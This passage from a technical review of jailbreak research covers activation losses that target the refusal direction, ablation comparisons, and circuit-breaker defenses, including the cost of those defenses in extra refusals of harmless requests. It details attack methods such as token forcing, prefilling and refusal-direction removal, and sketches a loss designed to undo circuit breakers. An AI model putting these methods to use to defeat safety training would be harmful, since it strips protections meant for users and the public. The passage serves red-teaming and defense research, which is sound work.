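| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

The push matters most in every model except Vicuna, where the request's projection matters more. On Qwen, the fitted chance that a typical suffix works on a typical request is about 3%, and increasing the push by one standard deviation raises it to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the chance only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

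The orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, and its sign differs between models. When it was the only measure in the regression, larger shifts were associated with more success in all four models, so the push probably explains some of that association. The orthogonal shift also measures only the size of a change, not its direction, so a suffix that weakens some other cause of refusal could have the same value as one that changes the subject.

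*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with other kinds of jailbreak. In tests of seven methods on five models, the prompts moved activations toward those of safe requests. But these findings are all correlations. Every suffix in the regression came from token forcing, and a suffix that makes the model likely to begin with "Sure" may lower the projection as a by-product. A search that aims for a large push could also achieve it in ways that none of these suffixes did.

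### Putting refusal back

Editing activations gives more direct evidence about causes. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tried to restore refusal in a jailbroken model. The jailbreak, which prefilled the response with "Sure, here is", had cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

A prefill comes after the prompt, so it can't change any activation at the prompt's tokens. When a prefill made the model answer requests it had refused, a probe on the last prompt token still rated those requests as equally harmful. A model can therefore comply while the activations that most of these losses target are the same as when it refused. This means that lowering the projection at the end of the prompt can't be the only way to prevent refusal, though it may be one way.

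Kwon then added various vectors to the activations under the prefill and counted how often the model refused again.

| Vector added | Refusals of harmful requests | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction, from a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests | 48% | 14% |
| Average difference between harmful requests that the model refused and ones it answered | 0% | – |
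| Average difference between the model's state during a normal refusal and under the prefill | 74% | 0% |

The vector in the second row came from a weaker prefill, under which the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. The 74% in the last row is for 100 requests that Kwon had not used to compute the vector. The same procedure gave 69% on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Adding this vector during the first half of the reply was enough. It raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%.

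Kwon concludes that no single direction can be used to control refusal, and that the last vector works because it carries the model's whole state. This seems too strong, because the "state" Kwon describes is a difference between two averages, which is also a single vector. Unlike the vector in the second row, it compares a normal refusal, where the model is writing "I can't help with that", with a prefilled response, where it is writing instructions. The vector therefore probably includes much of what the model uses to write refusal words. Kwon also estimated the unsuccessful vector from only 29 and 41 requests, which is few for a direction in more than a thousand dimensions.

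The same problem affects another of Kwon's results. The best direction from a difference of averages distinguished refused from answered requests with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a linear probe scored 0.85. A linear probe also uses a single direction, given by its weights, so the gap mainly suggests that a difference of averages finds a poor direction. Kwon instead takes it as a sign that the information is spread over many directions.

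A vector can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly and still give an attacker only partial control over refusal. In Kwon's experiments, the harm direction separated them with a score of 0.996, but adding it during the reply restored fewer than half of the refusals. The effect sizes may not carry over to attacks, because these experiments add refusal to a model that has stopped refusing, while an attacker's suffix has to remove it.

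### More than one refusal direction

A model may also have several directions that each affect refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They kept the model fixed and adjusted a vector until adding or removing it had the effects that Arditi and colleagues required of a refusal direction.

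They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A refusal cone with perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ is the set

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\},$$

and every direction in it should control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though in larger cones more of the sampled directions worked badly.

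Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker further on in the model. They therefore introduced a stricter test. Two directions $r_1$ and $r_2$ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

$$\cos(h, r_1)=\cos(h_{\text{without } r_2},\, r_1)\quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h, r_2)=\cos(h_{\text{without } r_1},\, r_2),$$

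so that removing either one leaves the other as strong as before. Even with this restriction, they found several directions whose removal caused harmful answers. On Gemma-2-2B, each further direction they removed raised the success rate, and with four it passed the rate for the usual difference of means.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, came to a similar view by averaging to compute a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Whichever direction they added or subtracted, the effect was much the same, but several components of refusal remained after they ablated one.

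This is consistent with the usual refusal direction having a causal effect, but it means that a loss on that direction alone can reach zero while something else still makes the model refuse. The other directions would show up in Ball and colleagues' orthogonal shift. That may be why the measure helps predict attack success on some models, but nobody has checked this.

### What a prompt can reach

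Edits can put a model in states that no text produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a version of this. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts. Each one produces a single activation at a given layer and position, so prompts reach only a scattering of isolated points in a continuous space. The proof has three steps:

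1. Take a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt. The squared distance between them is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind called real-analytic.
2. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero.
3. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the former.

With probability one, no prompt exactly reproduces the steered activation. This result holds for steering vectors computed as a difference of means, and earlier work shows that ordinary training preserves the property it relies on. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

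The theorem has little bearing on attacks, because an attacker doesn't need an exact match. A loss on the refusal direction only requires one number, the projection onto that direction, to be low enough, and leaves thousands of other dimensions free. An attack depends on how close a prompt can come to a match, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question open.

Their experiments don't settle the question either. They took steered activations from three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find one that matched. This search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but no token came close to matching the steered ones, even at the first position. But a prompt writer can change the first token's activation only by changing that token, so it can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary.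 The last token's activation depends on everything before it, so a suffix can change it in far more ways.

In another, more relevant experiment, they put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. As they added examples, the model's activations moved further from the steered ones, yet with 32 or more examples the model began to comply. A longer prompt changes activations for many reasons, so the distance alone is hard to interpret. Still, the result fits the prefill results, where the model also stopped refusing without entering the state that an edit produces.

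Steering a model's activations can also succeed where a simple attack on the reply fails. On a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist disturbances to its activations, steering worked on 91% of harmful requests, as measured by phrase matching, while forcing the reply to start with "Here" never worked.

There is good evidence for the weaker claim that a suffix can lower the projection. Ball and colleagues' most successful suffixes clearly suppressed the refusal direction through most of the model, and the least successful ones barely did. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that suffixes can be optimized to do this for a less obvious direction. They added a term to GCG's loss that penalized one of their independent directions, and the resulting suffixes greatly reduced it. These suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction with an edit did. But the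 loss also contained an ordinary target string, and there was no run without the extra term, so we can't tell whether the term made the attack stronger.

### A low loss and the same refusal

Thomas Winninger, who later led the work on Subspace Rerouting, tried the simplest form of the idea in a course project. *Exploring the use of Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks*, published under the pen name Le magicien quantique (2024), replaced GCG's loss with the cosine similarity between the activation at layer 15 and the refusal direction. The project tested whether, if successful suffixes are nearly perpendicular to this direction, optimizing a suffix for that property might make it successful.

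Activation losses did not make attacks stronger on Qwen-1.8B. A request for bomb-making instructions started with a similarity of 0.48. Editing the suffix by hand lowered this to 0.08, but the model still refused. The search then found a suffix with a similarity of −0.00014, and later one with −0.05. The model refused both, and no suffix in the project got the model to answer.

Winninger's explanation is that almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. With 2,000 dimensions, for example, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. An activation unrelated to refusal would therefore also have a similarity near zero, so such a value is weak evidence that the model has come to treat the request as harmless. Repeating the letter "x" after the request also lowered the similarity a good deal.

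Another possible explanation is that harmless requests have a similarity well below zero, and the suffixes did not lower the similarity enough. Or the later layers may have restored what the suffixes had removed at layer 15, as happened in the later project when a probe loss covered only one early layer. That project got much higher success rates by targeting several layers, so the failure on Qwen may be due more to this particular loss than to activation losses in general. The test also used only one small model and very few requests, as Le magicien quantique acknowledges.

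Premise 3 is the weakest of the four because of these results and because some suffixes, such as those of Cakar and colleagues, prevent refusal phrases but rarely produce an answer.

Optimizing for a target string has an advantage over using a loss that covers only the prompt's activations. When Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words, harmful content fell sharply. It also fell in a version of the model without safety training, from 64% to 25%, so most of the prefill's effect comes from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue what it has begun. Token forcing is meant to produce this effect through the prompt. A loss on the prompt's activations alone doesn't specify how the reply should open, so the attack depends on the model starting to answer by itself.

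### Is the new loss easier to minimize?

In one sense, the activation loss is clearly easier to minimize than GCG's loss. The search on Qwen-1.8B found the suffix with a similarity of −0.00014 in its third round, whereas GCG often runs for 500 rounds without making its target likely. But many prompts meet a condition on one number, including prompts that are no use to the attacker. This may explain both why the loss is easy to minimize and why minimizing it fails to produce answers.

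The values of the two losses also can't be compared directly, since one is a log-probability and the other depends on the scale of the activations. A fair test would give both losses the same computing budget and compare how many attacks succeed. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared optimizers, lower losses were associated with more jailbreaks and with replies closer to the target, but they used only token forcing.

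### Adding the push to GCG

Ball and colleagues did test whether aiming for a larger push helps. They changed GCG's loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}} - \lambda\cdot\text{push},$$

which amounts to adding the signed refusal loss, because the plain request's projection never changes during the search. They tried six values of $\lambda$ on Llama 3.2 1B, with 100 suffixes for each of 20 requests, and tested every suffix on all 20. Without the extra term, 552 of 40,000 combinations succeeded (1.4%). With the best weight it was 855 (2.1%), and with larger weights it fell to about 1%, which is worse than plain GCG.

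A similar reward for the orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000 at the smallest weight. At the largest weight, there were only two successes. The test used 100 suffixes per weight, and choosing the best of six weights afterward inflates the result, so I put little trust in the gain, but the decline at large weights is much clearer.

Too much weight on the refusal term can weaken an attack. Suppose a token swap lowers the refusal term by 2 but raises the token-forcing loss by 3. With equal weights of 0.5, the total rises by 0.5 and the search rejects the swap. With weights of 0.75 on the refusal term and 0.25 on token forcing, the total falls by 0.75 and the search accepts the swap, even though it makes the target reply less likely.

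In the regression, the push appeared to be by far the best predictor of success, but rewarding it improved the attack by less than one percentage point. The effect in the regression was also weakest on this model, so the gain might be larger on Qwen or Llama-2. We would also expect a small gain if a large push is partly a sign of a good suffix and only partly the reason the suffix works.

### Changing one part at a time

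The most careful comparison so far is in *TROPT*, where Ben-Tov and Sharif tested versions of a basic attack on Gemma-3-12B, changing one part of the basic attack in each version. The basic attack starts from random tokens and searches for a 20-token suffix using token forcing and the MAC optimizer. They ran each version on 15 harmful requests with three random seeds, producing 45 suffixes per version.

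Each suffix was appended to 100 harmful requests other than the one it was made for. A judge model, a version of the StrongREJECT judge, scored the replies, and the average score measures how universal the suffix is.

| Change to the basic attack | Median score compared with the basic attack |
|---|---|
| Margin loss in place of token forcing | Slightly lower |
| No further reward for target tokens above 60% probability | Lower |
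| Extra term for attention to the suffix | Slightly lower |
| Extra term for the refusal direction | Slightly higher |
| Target reply written by a jailbroken copy | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Imitation of the jailbroken copy's output probabilities | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Search started from a handwritten jailbreak | More than twice as high, but erratic |
| Handwritten jailbreak template around the request | Highest |

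The last row is weak evidence about the effect of optimization. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried the template with twenty exclamation marks in place of an optimized suffix, and it scored 72%, compared with 2% for the same exclamation marks without the template. Across the versions that used the template, optimizing a suffix on one request added at most about six points.

Neither of the loss terms computed from the model's activations consistently improved the attack, but changing the target text did. The better target came from a jailbroken copy, a public version of Gemma-3-12B whose makers had removed its refusal direction. The refusal direction therefore helped the attack mainly by making this copy possible, and using it as a loss term did very little.

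The run that imitated output probabilities is a version of Thompson and Sklar's student-teacher loss. It also used 20 tokens of text written by the copy, so its gain may come mostly from that text rather than from the imitation.

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison using suffixes optimized on ten requests at once, with seven seeds. Attacks using targets from the jailbroken copy reached about 2.9 times the median of the basic attack. The attention term, which had done slightly worse than the basic attack on single requests, did about 1.5 times as well as it here. A term that looks useless in one setting can therefore help in another, which is a reason to be cautious about dismissing the refusal term based on one model.

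### How far the comparison reaches

There are several reasons why the refusal term might do better elsewhere.

Ben-Tov and Sharif weighted the activation term at 0.75 and token forcing at 0.25, following the IRIS settings, which Huang and colleagues had chosen for Llama-3-8B. The size of a projection depends on the scale of a model's activations, so the same weights can give the activation term much more or less influence on Gemma. When Ball and colleagues varied the weight, their results ranged from a gain of about half to a loss of about a third. The result of a test at only one weight could fall anywhere in such a range.

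The score also measures performance on new requests, so a term could make the original request easier to jailbreak, as IRIS reports for Llama-3-8B, without changing the score. But the refusal direction comes from many requests, so suppressing it might be expected to help with all of them, which makes the small gain more surprising.

The basic attack may also have been stronger to begin with. Its target strings were varied, agreeable openings written by a language model, and its optimizer ranks above GCG. The refusal term in IRIS helped most clearly when used with a stock target and plain GCG, so it may mostly make up for a bad target.

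The experiment also added refusal and attention terms only to a token-forcing loss, and didn't test a refusal loss alone, a loss based on probes, or one that matches the activations of a compliant copy of the model. Gemma-3-12B has no special defense that acts on activations, and an activation loss seems most likely to matter against such a defense.

Even with these limits, *TROPT* gives better evidence about the refusal term than most of the larger gains reported elsewhere, because it kept the search, budget and judge the same.

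### When the loss and the target change together

IRIS changes the target along with the loss. To find out what the activation loss adds to such a method, one needs four runs with the same optimizer and budget:

| | Stock target | Target from a jailbroken copy |
|---|---|---|
| Token forcing only | A | B |
| Token forcing and activation loss | C | D |

Comparing D with A measures the combined effect of the activation loss and the good target. The difference between A and C is the effect of the activation loss when the target is poor, and the difference between B and D is its effect when the target is good. These effects may differ. If B is already close to D, an attacker with a good target gains almost nothing from the activation loss, even if C is far above A.

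The published ablations of IRIS leave out run B. *TROPT* reports runs A, B and C for a refusal term on Gemma, and B is clearly above C. Zhu and colleagues also got gains from better targets alone. Much of the gain from a method like IRIS could therefore come from its target, unless the paper shows otherwise.

The difference between B and D may also depend on the setting. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the two for the attention term. Adding the term to a target from the jailbroken copy raised the score further when they optimized suffixes on single requests, but lowered it when they optimized on ten requests at once. With ten requests, the term did help when combined with the ordinary target.

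## Circuit breakers and why attacks on output words stall against them

The loss on the refusal direction added almost nothing on Gemma-3-12B, which has no special defense. Circuit breakers are a harder target because they change the activations a model uses to write a harmful answer, however that answer begins. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method.

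Proponents of circuit breakers argue that refusal training leaves the model able to produce the harmful answer, and that training on known attacks mostly protects against those attacks. A developer can't list every prompt that might lead to instructions for a weapon, but can collect examples of such instructions. If the activations behind a harmful text are much the same whichever prompt produced it, disrupting those activations should stop attacks nobody has thought of yet. That assumption may fail for strange prompts, since *AmpleGCG-Plus* suggests that gibberish suffixes can produce activations unlike any in the defense's training data.

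### Representation rerouting

The main version of the method, representation rerouting, needs two data sets. The circuit breaker set has harmful requests and replies, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that had no safety training. They dropped any example that closely resembled a HarmBench request, so that the training data would not overlap with the test. The retain set has ordinary conversations and harmless requests from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse too much. For Llama-3-8B, they also added refusals of harmful requests to this set so that the model would keep refusing them.

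Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so getting it into the state that circuit-breaker training is meant to disrupt is hard. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from harmful training examples and kept only the reply. This lowered the average attack success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model being changed. If $h$ is the original activation for a token at one layer and $h'$ the new one, the two losses are

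$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h^\top h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h'\rVert_2 .$$

The rerouting loss applies to the circuit breaker set and is lowest when the new activation is perpendicular to the old one or points away from it. The retain loss applies to the retain set and is lowest when nothing has changed. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

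$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} .$$

For Llama-3, $\alpha$ is 10 and $T$ is 150, so the rerouting weight falls linearly from 10 to 5 over training while the retaining weight rises from 0 to 5. Training first breaks the harmful activations and then increasingly repairs the damage to everything else.

Zou and colleagues compute the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, on the tokens of both the request and the reply. They apply LoRA to layers 0 to 20 and leave the later layers unchanged. The procedure takes 20 minutes on one A100.

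Suppose the original activation is $(3,4)$. The table shows how each loss would score some possible replacements.

| New activation | Rerouting loss, if the text is harmful | Retain loss, if the text is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| $(3,4)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(6,8)$ | 1 | 5 |
| $(5,0)$ | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| $(4,-3)$ | 0 | 7.1 |
| $(40,-30)$ | 0 | 50.2 |
| $(-3,-4)$ | 0 | 10 |

Making the activation longer does not lower the rerouting loss, and the last three rows are equally good. The loss specifies only where the activation must not point, which leaves everything else open, including what the model should write instead. With thousands of dimensions, there are thousands of perpendicular directions. Zou and colleagues mention a refusal direction or an end-of-text token as possible targets but leave them for later work. They also tried sending activations toward random vectors, which either failed to train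 on Llama-3 or gave a higher ASR (9.7%).

Zou and colleagues checked the effect by prefilling Llama-3's reply with the start of some drug-making instructions. From layer 10 on, the new activations turned sharply away from the original ones while the model was still reading the prefilled words. In a similar test on Mistral-7B, with the drug's name broken up by hyphens, the change came only after the model had begun to write. They report that models under attack commonly show this second pattern, starting on harmful content and then switching to meaningless text. The activation vectors also often became much longer, though the loss has no term for increasing their length.

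### The original evaluation

Zou and colleagues tested ten conditions on HarmBench requests. They used HarmBench's classifier as the judge and checked its verdicts by hand. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for most of the conditions.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting | Mistral-7B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
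| TAP-T | 17.4% | 2.1% | 85.8% | 17.5% |
| AutoDAN | 3.7% | 0.0% | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Embedding-space attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Editing activations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Average of all ten | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

TAP-T is a black-box attack similar to PAIR, and the embedding-space attack uses GCG's loss. The attack that edits activations finds the main direction in which harmful and harmless prompts differ at each of ten layers, then uses it to push the model away from refusing. These directions are fixed in advance rather than optimized against the defense.

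A version of Mistral trained specifically against GCG resisted it slightly better, with GCG succeeding 7.8% of the time, but prefilling still worked 46.9% of the time. This supports the claim that rerouting carries over to attacks outside its training data. Rerouting also cut the success of optimized images from 91% to 14% in a model that reads images. In Llama-3 acting as an agent, it cut harmful function calls from 82% to 14% when the attacker forced the reply to begin with a call.

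Zou and colleagues also tried reading the activations instead of changing them. They trained a probe on the same two data sets and stopped the reply whenever the probe flagged a token. Across five of the attack settings, Llama-3's average ASR fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe and 6.8% with a small neural network, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. Those attackers did not know about the probe, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attack that optimizes against it.

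### The cost in refusals

The reported side effects of circuit breakers were small. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, compared with 20.6% for Claude 3 Opus.

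*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a July 2024 post from the group behind *FLRT*, reported a much worse result on a different test. Refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts meant to provoke mistaken refusals.

Both results can be right, because few WildChat requests are near the line between harmless and harmful. When the post's author rechecked 200 WildChat conversations, the refusal rates were close to those of Zou and colleagues. In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, the author says the defended model refused a request from someone with Covid who wanted treatment "without breaking the law". One reader replied that refusing such oddly worded requests seems acceptable. Another pointed out that the model does more than match words, since it also refuses veiled threats and harmful requests in French.

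The main problem in judging the defense is that a model can lower the attack success rate (ASR) simply by refusing more requests. Some of the drop from 38.1% to 3.8% may have come from the model refusing more readily rather than from its refusals becoming harder to bypass. That can't be the main explanation for the prefilling results, though, because in those attacks the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, past the point where it would usually refuse.

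Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found a similar side effect when they trained circuit breakers themselves with added examples of multi-turn attacks. Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 8% to 36% on OR-Bench and from 14% to 52% on PHTest, another list of harmless requests. Their explanation is that the rerouting loss pushes harmful activations away from their original position while the retain loss holds the refusals in the retain set in place, and together the two losses move most harmful activations toward refusal. The activations for harmless requests on sensitive subjects start out close to the harmful ones, so they move too.

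Lu and colleagues added a third loss that makes the activations of refusals perpendicular to those of such borderline requests. Refusals on OR-Bench fell back to 8%, while the attack success rate of their strongest multi-turn attack stayed at 16.5%. This suggests that much of the extra refusing isn't needed for protection, at least against multi-turn attacks.

### A forced opening without an answer

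The chance that a prompt $x$ produces a harmful answer beginning with the target $y^\star$ is a product:

$$P(y^\star \text{ and harmful} \mid x) = p(y^\star \mid x)\;\cdot\;P(\text{harmful} \mid x, y^\star).$$

Token forcing increases the probability that a model starts to comply, but it doesn't optimize the probability that the model continues. That is acceptable if a model that starts to comply usually continues, but circuit breakers are trained to make continuing unlikely.

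Suppose prompt A makes the model produce the target with probability 0.9, after which the model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. Prompt B produces the target with probability 0.3, after which the model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time. A then succeeds 0.9% of the time and B 6%. But A has the lower token-forcing loss (0.11 versus 1.20), so GCG keeps A, and nothing in the loss would lead the search to B.

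Prefilling roughly measures how often a reply turns harmful once it has the target opening, because the attacker writes that opening. In the original evaluation, prefilled replies turned harmful 84.9% of the time on plain Llama-3 and 3.3% of the time with rerouting. GCG succeeded 44.5% of the time on the plain model and 2.5% on the defended one. A better search could still have raised GCG's rate a lot on the plain model, but on the defended model GCG's rate was already close to that of prefilling. A suffix can also influence the continuation, so an attack could exceed 3.3%, but a search that scores only the opening would find such a suffix only by accident.

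Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, saw this happen with the embedding-space attack. The model produced the target string and then a row of "x" tokens, so the attack met its optimization objective without getting an answer. This happened partly because the attack had started its search from a row of x's, and a more meaningful starting text removed the problem.

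Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call a loss like this inconsistent, meaning that improving it doesn't reliably strengthen the attack. They kept GCG's search but replaced the fixed target with replies sampled from the model, which a judge scored for harmfulness. On Llama-3 with circuit breakers, this raised the ASR from 2% to 23%. The defended model often began to stutter late in its replies, so some of these successes may be poor answers. Even so, the result narrows the claim that attacks on output words stall to attacks that use a loss on a fixed opening, since a loss on the content of the whole reply does better.

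In an experiment on undefended Llama-3, Geisler and colleagues used the ordinary token-forcing gradient to propose token swaps and the judge-based loss only to choose among them. This worked surprisingly well, so the gradient was good enough, at least for that model, and the problem was how the search ranked its candidates.

### Gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say that a defense for an image classifier causes gradient masking if it has no useful gradients for finding adversarial inputs. The defense defeats the attacker's search, but the inputs still exist. This can happen because the defense includes a step with no proper derivative, adds randomness, or runs so many computations in a row that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference, seven depended on such effects, and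 Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

They list five signs of masking:

- Attacks that take one step beat attacks that take many.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on how far they may change the input still fail sometimes.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where gradient methods don't.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

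The original evaluation of circuit breakers already showed two of these. Without the defense, GCG beat PAIR on both models. With it, PAIR had the higher success rate, 7.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3 and 23.3% to 11.2% on Mistral, even though PAIR doesn't use the model's weights. The comparison isn't perfect, since PAIR rewrites the whole request and GCG only adds a suffix. The embedding-space attack succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama-3, although its input vectors were unrestricted. Schwinn and Geisler took that as a warning, because an unrestricted continuous attack should always succeed. Its success rate rose to 51.7% after they changed the optimizer and starting text, and to 100% when they also generated 20 replies per request and counted a success in any of them.

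Transferred attacks also suggest masking. Huang and colleagues used IRIS to make prompts on undefended Llama-3. One of these prompts worked on 25% of HarmBench requests against the circuit-breaker version, ten times the rate of GCG run directly on that version. But IRIS has a different loss, and this prompt came from a search with AutoDAN instead of GCG, so masking isn't the only possible reason for the gap.

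The results for plain AutoDAN are more informative because the method stays the same. Zou and colleagues ran it on the defended models and got a 0% success rate. Huang and colleagues ran it on undefended Llama-3, kept the best of 50 prompts, and got 34% on the defended Llama-3 and 70% on the defended Mistral. They used AdvBench requests and a different judge, Llama Guard 2, which may account for some of the difference, though probably not all of it.

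The token-forcing suffixes in *AmpleGCG-Plus* transferred badly. A generator trained on suffixes for undefended Llama-2 succeeded on only 10 of AdvBench's 520 requests against a version with circuit breakers, even with up to 200 tries per request. Circuit breakers clearly block many attacks outright, in addition to misleading the search.

The five signs can't settle the matter either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to treating them as a complete test, because some defenses mask gradients without showing these signs.

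Gradient masking in the strict sense may also be the wrong diagnosis here. AutoDAN doesn't follow gradients, and GCG checks the true loss of its candidates. If they fail on a defended model and prompts made elsewhere succeed, the loss values must be misleading too. Researchers sometimes look for masking by plotting the loss around an input. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows a loss surface so full of spikes that plain gradient descent was unlikely to work. With circuit breakers, the token-forcing loss could be smooth and easy to minimize, and the model would still write nonsense at the minimum.

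### What an activation loss could aim at

A judge-based loss scores how harmful a reply is, but it gives the search little guidance while every reply fails. Geisler and colleagues found that their judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Their attack did best against circuit breakers when they gave the search a harmful reply from an earlier attack on undefended Llama-3, succeeding on 50% of the requests for which such a reply existed. An activation loss might provide the missing guidance, since activations can move partway toward a harmful answer before any harmful text appears.

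Attackers have to infer which activations to target based on how the defense works. Suppressing the refusal direction makes sense if refusal is the only thing preventing the model from answering. In a rerouted model, a prompt that prevents refusal may only let the model write until its text triggers the rerouting and its output breaks down.

The more direct target is whatever the training moved. Take a harmful reply $t_1,\dots,t_K$ to the request $q$. The attacker can run the original model on $q$ and this reply, run the defended model on the attack prompt $x$ and the same reply, and minimize

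$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[1-\cos\!\big(h^{(20)}_{\text{defended}}(x,t_{1:i-1}),\; h^{(20)}_{\text{original}}(q,t_{1:i-1})\big)\Big].$$

This is close to the rerouting loss with its sign reversed. It is near 1 when the rerouting works perfectly and 0 when the prompt has undone it, and it covers the reply as well as the opening. Layer 20 is a natural choice for the same reason as in *FLRT*. The later layers are the same in both models, so activations that match at layer 20 in both direction and length should lead to nearly the same text. The attacker needs the original weights, which anyone can download for Llama-3 and Mistral.

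This could fail in two ways. First, there may be no prompt that restores the old activations, because the defense changed the weights that compute them. Second, the loss could be flat. If rerouting acts like a switch, nearly all prompts will have a cosine close to zero, and the search will again have no signal to follow. The squared distance has another drawback, which is that rerouted activations are often very long, so a search could reduce the distance a good deal just by shortening them.

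Two measurements suggest that preventing refusal isn't enough to defeat circuit breakers. When Zou and colleagues left refusals out of Llama-3's retain set, the average attack success rate fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, so the protection doesn't depend on preserving refusals. Pushing the model's activations away from refusal worked on 91.2% of requests before rerouting and 8.7% after.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest test. The researchers removed the refusal direction from versions of Chameleon-7B, a model that reads both text and images, with and without circuit breakers. They used separate judges for harmful replies and refusals. The last column gives the remaining replies, assuming none was judged both harmful and a refusal.

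| Chameleon-7B | Harmful | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction removed | 81.3% | 2.5% | about 16% |
| Circuit breakers, no attack | 1.3% | 81.3% | about 17% |
| Circuit breakers, refusal direction removed | 5.0% | 38.8% | about 56% |
| Circuit breakers, GCG | 10.0% | 37.5% | about 53% |

Removing the direction from the defended model cut refusals by more than half, but the model gave harmful answers to almost none of the prompts it stopped refusing. Rando and colleagues report that it often wrote gibberish full of special characters. The judges sometimes mistook this gibberish for a jailbreak, so the researchers did not count replies with more than 15 special characters as successes. These results come from one model, and the researchers' circuit breakers may have damaged it more than the original ones damaged Llama-3.

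Refusal still matters somewhat. The defended Chameleon refused more than a third of requests even with the direction removed, and the extra refusals on OR-Bench suggest that rerouted Llama-3 also often refuses instead of breaking down. Huang and colleagues' results with transferred prompts were mixed. Adding the IRIS loss to AutoDAN raised its success on the defended Llama-3 from 34% to 46% but lowered it on the defended Mistral from 70% to 56%. This may be because Mistral had little refusal training, which would leave less for a refusal loss to suppress. However, the prompts all came from Llama-3, and each figure rests on a single prompt tested on 50 requests.

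The second half of the argument is that matching activations addresses the mechanism. The evidence for this so far comes from *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, which reports easily breaking the defended Llama-3 with the activation-matching loss from *FLRT*.

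## The attacks that broke circuit breakers

Several attacks have gotten harmful answers from models with circuit breakers, and two reportedly did so on every request. Most differ in more than one way from the GCG runs that failed, so their success could come from a new loss, a better search, a more helpful starting text or more tries. Only a gain from the loss would be evidence that attackers need to use hidden activations.

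### Activation matching on the defended model

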